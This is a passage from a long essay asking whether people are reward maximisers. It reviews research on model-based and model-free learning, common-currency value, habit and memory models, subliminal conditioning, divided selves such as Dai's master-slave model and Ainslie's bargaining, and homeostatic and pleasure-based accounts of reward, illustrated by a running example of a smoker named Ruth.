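People used both model-free learning and planning. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but this effect was stronger after the usual transition than after the unusual one, as planning predicts. Researchers usually model this as a weighted average of the values the two methods give. With equal weights, the left lever in our example is worth 0.56 and the right lever 0.54, so the player has little reason to prefer either.

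However, a good fit to this mixture can be misleading. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) reports a variant in which the fitted model indicated a lot of planning, but the participants' raw choices didn't show it. After some rewards, they repeated a choice less often than even a purely model-free learner would. The suggested explanation is forgetting, since the task had six options and people can keep only a few in mind.

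The model-free part of the mixture supports the learning claim. The planning part comes closer to pursuit, since the player uses what she knows about the rooms to get paid. But she is pursuing the payment. Turner's test would require offering her the brain's reward signal without the payment, which this task never does.

### One scale for everything

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks something like this model holds for human action in general. He calls his view valuationism and set it out in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). *Beyond Deliberation*, a 2026 conference abstract, summarises it as the view that people consult representations of value at each decision, and that their prior intentions explain little.

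A reward maximiser needs a way to compare unlike things. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that people compare food, money, safety and leisure on a single scale, which represents how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. Unlike the economist's utility function, his scale is meant to describe the mechanism by which people decide, and that description could be false.

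Part of his evidence is that reinforcement-learning models have succeeded in explaining attention, working memory and self-control as well as choice. He also cites brain imaging showing that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of an option, whether that is food, money, an attractive face or a moral outcome. This activity also predicts how people will trade these goods against one another. Models in which people add up advantages across attributes, such as a car's price, safety and style, predict both choices and reaction times well.

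He adds what he calls the "How else?" argument. With ten kinds of goods there are 45 pairs, and someone without a common scale might need a separate rule for trading each pair. If one of them, say a food, stopped being nourishing, she would have to revise nine of those rules, whereas with a common scale she would revise one number. This shows why a common scale would be useful, but it doesn't establish that brains have one.

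*Beyond Deliberation* identifies a gap in valuationism. A person who has settled on a career stops considering some other jobs before she works out what they are worth, including jobs she would value highly. A process that responded only to value couldn't exclude them. Similarly, if Ruth has decided to quit smoking, she may turn down a cigarette without weighing it. The abstract reports no experiment, but the point is plausible, and a valuationist would have to explain such refusals by the value of sticking to plans.

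If Sripada is right, people represent something that they act to increase, which is a version of the pursuit claim. But by "value" he means an estimate of how good an option is, and he explicitly sets aside how value relates to pleasure. A woman who puts a high value on her daughter's education is pursuing the education. Her estimate helps her choose a school, but she need not want the estimate itself to be high. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats it as an open empirical question whether people are reinforcement-learning agents whose aims come from a fixed reward function.

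### An orange or a car

Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain usually chooses without calculating values on a common scale, even if it can do so when it has to. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to calculate the value of either. She takes the orange if she is thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere.

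People have other ways to choose when the options are closer. With the "priority heuristic", a person compares options on the most important attribute and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. This rule reproduces the Allais choices and some circular preferences without computing any overall value. Bees choose a new home piecemeal too. A scout checks three or four of about twenty features of a site, estimates them badly and reports back, and the scouts then compete to recruit followers for their sites. The swarm usually chooses as if it had ranked the sites, without any bee having done so.

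Hayden and Niv also question the evidence from brain recordings. In an early study, cells in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. If the cells encoded value on a common scale, their response to an option should not change with the alternative. Their activity may instead reflect the result of a comparison already made.

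A later experiment offered monkeys four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, and researchers could tell from the cells' activity which amount was on offer. This isn't conclusive either, because the cells might represent four separate outcomes rather than four points on a scale. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which as far as they knew nobody had tried. If the cells do use a scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres together should produce the same pattern of activity as a single offer of 0.10.

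Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, reject the common scale on more general grounds. They hold that people can compare two things only with respect to some "covering value", which depends on their goals at the time. The thirsty person compares the orange and the car as ways to quench thirst, so her answer doesn't show which is better overall.

Sripada replies that people may use a common scale to choose among methods of deciding, even when they don't use it to choose among options. Someone who picks a flat by rent alone hasn't weighed its overall value, but she may have learned from experience that checking one attribute is quick and usually works well enough. Sripada cites experiments in which people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. This is what we would expect if people weighed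 the benefits of planning against the effort, rather than following a fixed rule of planning whenever the stakes are high.

This is good evidence that people weigh the time and effort that thinking takes. It is weaker evidence for valuationism, because the more ways value can influence a choice, the harder it is to find a choice that counts against the view. It also changes the pursuit claim a good deal, since a person who uses a shortcut because it has worked before isn't comparing the options by how much value each would bring.

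### Does a reward learner need values?

Hayden and Niv propose instead that people learn policies directly. Suppose an animal has four levers that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it learned by estimating values, it would arrive at 1, 2, 3 and 3. A policy learner adjusts only its tendency to press each lever, and might end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would then always press the third lever, which is as good as any, but its tendencies would not show that the fourth lever is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

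In 2011, Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw had participants choose between two options and then showed them what each would have paid. The participants' choices and brain signals suggested that their preference for one option rose as their preference for the other fell, as if they were learning which to prefer rather than how much each was worth.

In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn about one pair of options that sometimes paid a reward and another pair that sometimes brought a punishment. When participants later chose between options from different pairs, they tended to prefer the better option from the punishment pair to the worse option from the reward pair, even though it was worth less on average. For example, if the punishment option lost £1 a quarter of the time and the reward option won £1 a quarter of the time, they would be worth −25p and 25p on average.

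A policy learner would make this mistake because it would have learned to choose one option and avoid the other. So the result counts against the claim that people store absolute values. If the reward is money, it also counts against the descriptive claim, since people made choices that lost them money. A modeller could still keep values in the explanation by rescaling them to the range on offer, and Hayden and Niv accept that such models explain some similar effects.

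Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that policy learning doesn't get rid of value. A common rule for adjusting a policy is:

Δθ = α × R × ∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy, and changing them in the direction ∇log π(a|s) makes the learner more likely to take action a in state s. R is the return that followed the action, and α sets the size of the change. The learner repeats an action more often if the return was high. But that return is an estimate of the action's value, so the learner needs value to learn, though not to act.

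Immediate reward can't replace the return, because a learner that used only today's reward would learn to avoid the dentist. This difference tends not to show up in experiments, because in most of them each choice is rewarded immediately and doesn't affect later choices, so reward and value coincide.

Sripada makes the same point to defend the common scale, which on his account operates while a policy learner is learning. He is right, but he thereby concedes Hayden and Niv's main point, that a person may choose without consulting a value. Twenty years of nicotine could have left Ruth with a strong tendency to light up and no stored estimate of how good a cigarette is, in which case the learning claim would be true of her but the pursuit claim would be false.

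### Repeating a mistake

Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts even the learning claim in its usual form. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025), she reanalysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants saw a picture, pressed one of three keys and found out whether they were right. They had to learn the correct keys for two to six pictures at a time, and each picture came up 10 to 15 times.

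People can remember the answers for two or three pictures, but when there are six they can't remember them all, so a slower process has to help. Researchers usually assume that this process learns from reward, as in the temporal-difference rule.

Collins tested the assumption by looking at people's errors. Each picture had two wrong keys. If people learn from being told they are wrong, then when they err again they should tend to press the wrong key they have tried less often. People did this when they had few pictures to learn. The tendency disappeared with sets of six pictures in four of the five datasets that included them. In two datasets, people's late errors with large sets were more often ones they had already made repeatedly.

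The model that best fitted these errors combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens the link between a picture and a key each time the person presses that key for that picture, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the link between a picture and a wrong key has strength 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. After an error, a reward learner weakens the link to 0.3 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.27, while the habit process strengthens it to 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.37.

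A learner with only this habit process would do no better than chance. But if working memory chooses the correct key more often than not, the habit process strengthens the habit of pressing that key more than the others. In Collins's simulations of a simple two-option task, the resulting habits looked much like those of a reward learner, which may be why psychologists have so often attributed such habits to reward.

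In Ruth's case, this would mean that lighting up after coffee became automatic because she did it thousands of times, and nicotine mattered mainly by giving her a reason to do it in the first place. But we can't infer this from people pressing keys for feedback, since nicotine acts on the brain in a way that the word "correct" does not. Collins doesn't rule out a third process that does learn from reward. A model with all three processes fitted her data less well but could also reproduce the pattern of errors, and other tasks might reveal the third process.

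Her results are largely consistent with the claim that people behave as reward maximisers would, because most participants did learn the right keys. Two processes can together make a person look like a reward learner, even though neither process is one by the usual definition.

### What a running average forgets

Collins compared models that she had written by hand, so she might have missed a better reward-learning model. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested a whole class of models at once. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options. Each option gave between 1 and 100 points, and the amounts drifted over 150 rounds.

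The researchers began with the best standard model they could find. It keeps a running estimate of each option's value, lets the estimates of unchosen options fade, and adds a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced parts of this model with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from the data, and trained each version to predict people's choices. Finally, they tested the models on participants whose data had not been used in training.

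| Model | What it adds | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | – | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Any rule for updating a value from the latest reward and the old value | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The values of the other options affect the update | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | A separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No fixed structure | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Letting the network learn its own update rule made almost no difference, and the rule it learned was close to the standard one. So the standard rule is about as good as any that keeps only one running value per option, but one value per option isn't enough. Adding a memory closed the whole gap between this model and the unrestricted network.

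Suppose one option paid 40 and then 60, and another paid 80 and then 60. The standard model keeps a running average of each option's rewards. If that average starts at 50 and moves halfway towards each new reward, it ends at 52.5 for the first option and 62.5 for the second, so the model is more likely to repeat the second. People were more likely to repeat the first, as if they expected a rising payoff to keep rising. They also tended to stay with one option for long stretches and then try all four options in turn, a pattern that only the model with a memory reproduced well.

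The successful model converts each new reward directly into a value that drives its choices, without computing a prediction error for that value. How strongly it responds to the reward depends on its memory of earlier rewards. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for a task of the same design, using programs that an AI system wrote to fit the data. In the simplified program, the latest reward overwrites the old value of the chosen option, so the program doesn't learn about that option gradually.

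In *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience* (2025), participants who were told to ignore certain past outcomes adjusted their preferences accordingly. Someone who had kept only a running average couldn't do this, because the average doesn't preserve the individual outcomes.

It is uncertain how far these findings extend beyond such tasks. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* (2025) compared several hybrid models of how people and other primates adjust when the rewarded option suddenly changes, and the Context-ANN predicted best. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everybody, and acknowledge that some of its advantage may come from differences between people rather than from how each person learns.

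The textbook version of the learning claim, in which a single number per option sums up the past, fails here. Past rewards still shaped people's choices, but through a richer memory than a single number per option. The descriptive claim does reasonably well. Participants averaged about 67 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and always picking the best option scores 100, which would require knowing the payoffs in advance.

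Eckstein and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour regardless of how many points they won, yet participants pursued points for hundreds of rounds. They may have wanted the points themselves, or to do well, or to make a dull task more interesting. All the models in the table use points as the reward, so they can't be used to distinguish these motives.

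## Is the conscious self the part of a person that maximises?

A model that predicts a person's choices describes the whole person. It doesn't show whether those choices were made by the part of her that is aware of things, weighs reasons and can report them.

Ruth consciously resolved on Sunday night not to smoke, but gave in on Monday morning. Her conscious self may still be the part that maximises, held back by old habits. It may instead be a tool that the rest of her brain uses for purposes she never learns about. Or her brain may make all the choices and merely represent itself as having someone in charge.

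### Learning from symbols nobody sees

If people could learn from rewards only when they were aware of what they were learning about, consciousness would play at least some part in the maximising. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested whether this awareness is necessary in *Subliminal instrumental conditioning demonstrated in the human brain* (2008). They flashed an abstract symbol on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, between two patterns that masked it. The participant then either gambled or played safe, which paid nothing. Depending on the symbol, a gamble won £1, lost £1 or paid nothing.

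In a separate test, participants couldn't tell whether two masked symbols were the same or different. Yet they came to gamble more often after the winning symbols than after the losing ones. Activity in the ventral striatum also rose and fell with the prediction errors that a reinforcement-learning model calculated. The brain seemed able to learn the value of something the person had never knowingly seen.

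Lina Skora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021). In a similar task, their participants learned when they could see the symbols but not when the masks hid them. They used Bayesian statistics, which can support the claim that nobody learned anything, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find learning.

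The two results probably differ because it is hard to establish that someone saw nothing. Suppose a participant glimpses the symbol on one trial in ten, responds correctly on those trials and guesses on the rest. She will be right 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time. In an awareness test of 40 trials, she would average 22 correct answers, which is too close to the 20 expected from guessing to show that she saw anything. Over hundreds of gambles by many participants, the same advantage could become detectable and be mistaken for unconscious learning.

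The negative result has a weakness too, since a mask strong enough to remove awareness may also leave the brain too little information to learn from. But the claim that people learn from unseen symbols is more surprising, and it hasn't held up well. For now, it is safer to assume that this kind of learning needs awareness of the cue.

Even so, the conscious self need not be doing the maximising. Participants in both experiments knew that they were gambling and saw what they won. Similarly, Ruth can be fully aware of her morning coffee without knowing that twenty years of nicotine have raised the value of smoking while she drinks it.

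### A planner that allows for its habits

Planning is a more plausible role for the conscious self. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the "I" who exerts willpower is the mind's planning module. It makes long-term plans and competes with simpler instincts, and which side wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has been reinforced more. If he is right, Ruth's resolution is at a disadvantage on Monday because reaching for the packet has been rewarded within seconds thousands of times, while her plans to quit have hardly ever been rewarded.

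Alexander calls this his best guess but raises a difficulty with it. A person can feel the desire to binge on Doritos while she is trying to resist it. So the conscious self seems to include more than the part that plans, and consciousness can't be what distinguishes that part from the parts that compete with it.

The planner seems to take its model-free rivals into account. In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* (2021), Rani Moran, Mehdi Keramati and Ray Dolan had participants choose repeatedly among several options. As participants collected rewards, they developed model-free tendencies to pick some of the options. Every so often, the researchers let them decide which options would give higher rewards. Participants tended to assign the higher rewards to the options that their model-free tendencies currently favoured.

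An example shows why this is sensible. Say a player has two prizes, 10 and 2, to place on two levers, and habit will make her pull the left lever 70% of the time whatever she intends. If she puts the 10 on the left, she can expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 per pull. If she puts it on the right, she can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. If she believed she would always carry out her plans, she would expect 10 either way and wouldn't care where the prizes went.

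The finding is less impressive if people simply favour options they already like, without predicting anything. But if the interpretation is right, the planner treats the person's own habits as part of its environment, much as Ruth might switch to tea because she knows what she does when she drinks coffee. This fits the narrow sense of the conscious self, the part that encounters a craving as something outside itself. The finding doesn't show whether the planning is conscious, since a player who placed the prizes well without being able to explain why would produce the same data.

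### An agent with a hidden manager

In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai describes an imaginary agent whose conscious part gets its aims from an unconscious part.

The unconscious part, which he calls the master, wants health, sex, status and power, and these aims never change. It can't act, but it controls the conscious part, the slave, which chooses everything the agent does. The master controls the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its aims. For example, the master may make the slave obsessed with number theory, because a famous mathematician has status. If politics later offers better prospects, the master removes the obsession. The agent then has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time, without knowing where it came from.

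This resembles the case of Alice, who could influence Bob only by choosing his reward function, except that Bob now doesn't know Alice exists and she can change the function whenever she likes. Like Bob, the conscious part does maximise a reward, but someone else chose that reward to serve their own goal.

Dai's agent has some familiar traits. It enjoys pleasure but doesn't want to be wireheaded (to get its reward signal directly from a device). Someone attached to such a device has little chance of sex or status, so the unconscious part makes the agent averse to it. The agent can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once its power is secure.

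Dai meant the model as a test for anyone who hopes to extract a person's true preferences, because it isn't obvious whose preferences to extract. One could treat the agent as a single individual whose true aims are health, sex, status and power. Number theory is then only a subgoal, like the task of a subroutine in a larger program. But only the conscious part experiences anything, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also runs the agent's daily life. If it got the chance to do something irreversible for altruistic reasons, it could defeat the unconscious part before its altruism was removed.

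One could instead extract the preferences of the conscious part alone. But these change, so the result would depend on the day of the extraction, and Dai says this dependence on chance seems wrong to him. One reader replied that we don't usually mind chance in our desires. A man who met his wife because he missed a train loves her no less for it. This is a good reply about chance, but it doesn't address the fact that preferences change. The husband still loves his wife the next day, while the former number theorist now thinks his old aim was a mistake, and no extraction can satisfy both his earlier and his later self.

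The last option, which Dai associated with the economist Robin Hanson, is a compromise between the two parts. Dai said he didn't understand its rationale and asked someone to explain it.

He acknowledged that his model leaves out a good deal, and readers attacked its assumption that the unconscious part is a clever manager. One argued that if this part could turn pain on and off to serve its aims, torture wouldn't hurt, because the pain doesn't help the victim's status. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he found it easier to think of a person as a slave with no master. Evolution built the mechanisms that reward and punish us, but they don't pursue any coherent goal now, and much of what they do makes little sense in a modern environment. These objections seem right to me only if the model is treated as psychology.

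The question of whose preferences to extract would arise for any agent whose conscious aims were shaped by a process with different aims or no aims at all.

### Whose side to take

Hanson replied that the conscious part could compromise by adopting aims closer to those of the unconscious part, so that the unconscious part would need to rewrite them less often. The number theorist might admit that he likes applause and choose a career that provides some. Hanson saw a drawback, because hypocrisy often helps people win allies, and someone who accepts his lower motives may find it harder to hide them. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which tells a high-minded story about decisions made mostly for profit.

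This is sensible advice on how to live, but it can't by itself identify one true reward function, because utility scales have arbitrary units. Suppose the conscious part gives mathematics 1 and politics 0, while the unconscious part gives the reverse. If we add the numbers, the two careers tie. Multiplying the unconscious part's numbers by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, but politics now wins by 10 to 1. Someone has to decide how much each part counts, because the preferences of the two parts don't determine this.

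Alexander rejects the compromise and sides with the conscious mind. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), he considers a man who loses his family through drinking and says he wants to stop. A cynic would say that the man prefers whiskey to his family and claims otherwise because people judge an unrepentant drunk more harshly. The more common view is that he really wants to stop, but some unconscious force takes over his actions.

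Alexander thinks the two descriptions agree that the man's conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. They differ only in which preference counts as real. Alexander also points out that people struggle with themselves in private. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, which would be odd if he only wanted others to think he preferred to work.

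Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, has moral views and has experiences. He added in the discussion that his obsessive-compulsive disorder produces urges, such as to close a door eighty-two times, and that he sees no reason to give them the respect he would give a person. Critics objected that only his conscious mind had judged conscious minds to be superior. Alexander replied that one could dismiss any reasoned belief that way, including belief in evolution.

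His reply is fair, but the door is an easy case. A woman who has decided to become a surgeon but feels dread every morning on the way to the hospital might do well to take the dread seriously. Being conscious gives a part of the mind a claim to moral concern, but it doesn't guarantee that this part has the better judgement or that its aims explain what the person does.

Alexander later amended Dai's model in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010) so that the unconscious part controls actions and the conscious part mainly controls speech. The conscious part sincerely believes in its admirable goals, which makes it a convincing spokesman. The unconscious part acts on those goals just often enough to keep other people and the conscious part convinced. Alexander once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. He could have given money or refused, but crossing the street let him keep both his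 money and his belief in his own compassion.

The amendment covers akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, which Dai had set aside. It predicts less akrasia when people can impress others only by reaching a goal, not just by being seen to work towards it. One reader who drew out this prediction wasn't sure it held in his own life, though one person's experience would be weak evidence either way. Other readers noted that many people have openly selfish conscious goals, which we wouldn't expect if the conscious self were a spokesman selected for looking admirable.

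The commenter pjeby rejected the whole division, arguing that a person has one set of preferences. On this view, the drunk prefers to drink and also prefers that nobody think so, and what he says and does is the best way he has found to get both. The "unconscious mind" is only whatever he isn't paying attention to at the moment. Another commenter, torekp, thought it harmless to distinguish conscious and unconscious mental processes, but objected to imagining the unconscious ones as a second mind with coherent plans.

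That criticism counts against both Dai's master and Alexander's scheming unconscious. But a single set of fixed preferences can't easily explain why Ruth throws away her cigarettes on Sunday and buys more on Monday. In the discussion of Dai's model, pjeby accepted that simple utility maximisation fits people less well than models that account for time, such as George Ainslie's.

### Selves that bargain

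In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist Ainslie divides a person into successive selves. He starts from hyperbolic discounting, which makes Ruth's preferences on Monday conflict with her preferences on Sunday. Her Monday self is no more conscious than her Sunday self, and each can maximise its own discounted reward.

Ainslie thinks willpower comes from bargaining among these successive selves. Suppose smoking is worth 4 to Ruth on the day, abstaining is worth 7 one day later, and k is again 1 a day, so that a reward counts for half after one day's delay, a third after two and a quarter after three. Considering today alone, she compares 4 with 7/2 = 3.5 and smokes. The result changes if she treats today's choice as settling the next few days as well:

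| Days the choice covers | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3.5 + 2.33 = 5.83 |
| 3 | 4 + 2 + 1.33 = 7.33 | 3.5 + 2.33 + 1.75 = 7.58 |

Monday's Ruth can't force Wednesday's Ruth to abstain. But she predicts what she will do on Wednesday partly from what she does on Monday, so if she smokes on Monday, she has less reason to expect to resist later. Each self therefore has a reason to cooperate as long as she expects her successors to do the same. This explains why people who break a rule look for an exception that won't set a precedent, such as smoking only at weddings.

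The bargain works only while Ruth believes that today's choice is a good guide to later ones, and she may stop believing this after enough broken resolutions. While the bargain lasts, she has willpower without a separate part of her mind supplying it.

One can also divide a person by needs. The psychologist Robert Kurzban argues in *Hypocrisy* that brains consist of specialised systems, some of which work against each other, and that it is a mistake to look for a single source of everything a person says and does.

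*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Zack Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) explores why such an arrangement might be useful. The paper's simulated agents had to keep several bodily quantities, comparable to food and water, near their proper levels. Some agents learned from one overall measure of success, while others had a separate learner for each need and added the learners' values together to choose an action. For example, if going to the orchard is worth 5 to the hunger learner and 3 to the thirst learner, and going to the spring is worth 1 and 6, the agent goes to the orchard because its total is 8 and the spring's is 7.

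The agents with several learners adapted better than the unified agents when the world changed and coped better as the number of needs grew. They also explored without the added exploration rule that the unified agents required, because their different needs took them to different places.

These simulations suggest why evolution might have produced divided minds, but they can't show that it did. They also qualify the idea that a mind with several selves can't maximise a single quantity. The agent that goes to the orchard has two learners with separate rewards, and it still picks the action with the highest total, though neither learner has a claim to be its real self.

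### The felt decider

Ruth nevertheless feels that a single someone inside her makes her decisions. In *The Active Self* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the decider she feels is a concept the brain learns as part of its model of itself, in much the same way as it learns its concepts of other people.

The brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. When we watch a woman reach for a cup of coffee, we can predict that she will drink it, but not each movement of her hand. The brain represents this pattern, a predictable end reached by unpredictable means, as her wanting the coffee. A child who has learned this pattern from other people then finds it in her own mind. When an idea appeals to her, plans for carrying it out follow, but she can't foresee what they will be. Her brain represents this as the work of something inside her that wants things, which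 Byrnes calls the Active Self.

He explains motivation without it, through valence, his term for roughly how motivating a thought is. A thought with positive valence stays in mind and sets off planning, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought. He also distinguishes the thought of a thing from the thought of oneself in relation to it. For Ruth, the thought of a cigarette has positive valence, but the thought of herself smoking again has negative valence.

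According to Byrnes, the brain attributes a desire to the Active Self mainly when the thought about oneself has positive valence. Ruth therefore says "I want to quit", but describes the craving as an urge that comes over her. The wish to quit and the craving come from the same brain, and both can produce plans. Byrnes describes someone who is trying to give up smoking and takes a cigarette from the bottom of his father's bag, carefully putting everything else back. He carries out a plan with several steps, but he probably wouldn't say that he decided to do it.

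In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes applies this to someone who wants to get up but is enjoying her pillow. She finds both the thought of herself getting up and the feel of the pillow attractive. Willpower means keeping her attention on the thought of getting up so that the pillow doesn't displace it. Byrnes suggests this often fails because holding attention in place is itself unpleasant. The effort outweighs the attraction of getting up if she holds it too firmly, but the pillow comes back to mind if she relaxes too much.

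Resolutions also have an advantage over cravings because an elaborate plan usually requires thinking about oneself. If Ruth plans to visit a friend who smokes, so that the smell will weaken her resolve, she has to picture herself giving in, which is unpleasant enough to stop her planning. Her cravings therefore lead mostly to quick, simple plans, while she can use everything she knows about her own mind to keep her resolutions. This would explain why the planner in Moran, Keramati and Dolan's experiment seems so much like the conscious self.

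Some of Byrnes's account is speculative, since he knows of no experiment that has measured the brain signal he proposes for the cost of attention. He has better support for the claim that choosing doesn't depend on the felt decider. Some experienced meditators report that they have lost all sense of making decisions, yet several of them went on energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. Their reports of that loss may be inaccurate.

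Byrnes goes further and says that the Active Self corresponds to nothing. This follows partly from his definition, which says that the Active Self's wanting has no prior cause. Someone who thinks her deciding self has causes, like anything else in nature, could identify it with the thoughts about herself that guide her plans. On Byrnes's account, those thoughts exist and affect what she does.

On either reading, the brain represents Ruth as wanting what she likes to picture herself doing, not as pursuing reward. Those wants include quitting smoking, but not the pleasure of the cigarette she has with her coffee.

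## What in a person would count as the true reward?

Ruth's true reward would have to fill both roles in de Font-Reaulx's puzzle. It would have to be a simple innate signal that she learns from, and also what she is trying to achieve. He calls the quantity a person is ultimately trying to achieve "basic value", to distinguish it from a learner's estimates of value.

An engineer writes the reward function for most reward-maximising programs, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them. In nature, nobody specifies the reward. Juechems and Summerfield observe in *Where does value come from?* that the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches the brain through the ordinary senses, so the brain has to work out for itself how good these things are.

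### Food, sex and harm

Perhaps evolution wired reward signals to a short list of events, such as eating rich food, having sex and getting hurt, and everything else gets its value by predicting them. A £20 note would then be worth having because it predicts dinner, much as the sound predicted cheese for the mouse. De Font-Reaulx calls this view nativism and thinks it suits the temporal-difference rule best, because the same events always produce the same signal.

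The list may be longer than that. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites evidence that very young children in all the cultures studied help other people and seek their company, and that children explore out of curiosity even when they gain nothing else by it. If company is on the list, Ruth may see her friends for their company itself, rather than as an indirect way to get food.

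Even so, a mathematician who spends ten years on a proof would be doing it only for the food, company or satisfied curiosity it might bring. De Font-Reaulx objects that this turns science and love into mere means, an old complaint against the theory that people pursue only pleasure. He also objects that if the signal itself is the reward, the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Compulsive phone scrolling comes close to this, but we regard it as something gone wrong and can sometimes stop when we think about it.

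A nativist could reply that innate signals only train people. But then nativism gives no account of what people are after.

The list also can't fully explain the signal, because a hamburger is more rewarding to someone who is hungry than to someone who has just eaten.

### Distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an event does for the body. The body tries to keep its temperature, water, blood sugar and so on at certain levels, the set points. The further it is from them, the greater the animal's "drive":

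D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

H is the present state of the body, h₁ is the level of one variable, such as water, and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. If an event changes the body by K, for example by adding some water, its reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n = 4 and m = 2, and there is only one need, drive is the square of the shortfall. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and each drink supplies 2 units.

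| Drink | Distance from set point | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, then 2 | 16, then 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2, then 0 | 4, then 0 | 4 |
| Third | 0, then 2 too much | 0, then 4 | −4 |

The same water is less rewarding with each drink and eventually becomes a punishment. The reward also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal is also 4 units short of food, the first drink reduces its drive only from 22.6 to 16.5, for a reward of 6.1 instead of 12. This fits experiments in which hunger suppresses an animal's interest in sex.

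Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, as long as an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also minimises its discounted total of drive. A version with separate time steps shows why. If D₀ is the drive now, D₁ the drive one step later and so on, then the rewards are D₀ − D₁, D₁ − D₂ and so on. Discounting and adding them gives:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

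The animal can't change D₀, so it can increase its return only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, leaving only the difference between the first and the last. A week spent close to dying of thirst would then score as well as a comfortable week that ended in the same state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals discount to avoid this, which adds a fourth interpretation of γ to Jensen's three.

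The theory therefore explains why the teaching signal benefits the animal, which nativism left to evolution. But animals also work for things that don't reduce any need. Hungry animals seek out saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, while others showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs.

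Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain can't wait for digestion, so it uses taste to estimate what a food or drink will do, and calculates the reward from this estimate, K̂, instead of the true effect, K. This explains why saccharin is rewarding, since its sweetness makes the estimate too high, and why water put directly into the stomach isn't, since the animal can't taste it. However, they acknowledge that their proof holds only if the estimate is unbiased. Their reply also separates two roles that reward was supposed to fill, because the animal learns from an estimate but the thing worth achieving is a stable body.

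A stable body can't be all that a person wants, though. A hunger striker deliberately moves her body away from its set points, and Ruth's blood sugar doesn't explain why she wants to be fair to her sister.

### Wanting and liking

Pleasure looks better suited to both jobs, since a baby can feel it and an adult can seek it. Shenhav, in *The affective gradient hypothesis*, proposes that feeling is the only kind of value that drives action, apart from habits. He includes feelings as mild as the satisfaction of an ordinary lunch, and holds that everything a person experiences, remembers or imagines comes with some degree of feeling. Someone writing a grant application may have in mind the relief of submitting it, the dread of missing the deadline, her growing hunger and an unread email. Each thing she could do next brings some of these closer and puts others further off. On this view, she does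 whatever promises to improve her feelings most, giving more weight to the possibilities that seem most vivid and likely.

This means Shenhav doesn't have to explain how the brain turns feelings about meals and holidays into a separate, unfeeling measure of value. He also thinks it explains where goals come from, since a goal is a situation that a person expects to feel good.

Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise makes pleasure part of desire. For him, to want something is to picture it and respond to the picture with some pleasure. Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to continue. Carruthers replies that someone who enjoys finishing a tedious job doesn't want the enjoyment to continue, or want another tedious job to finish.

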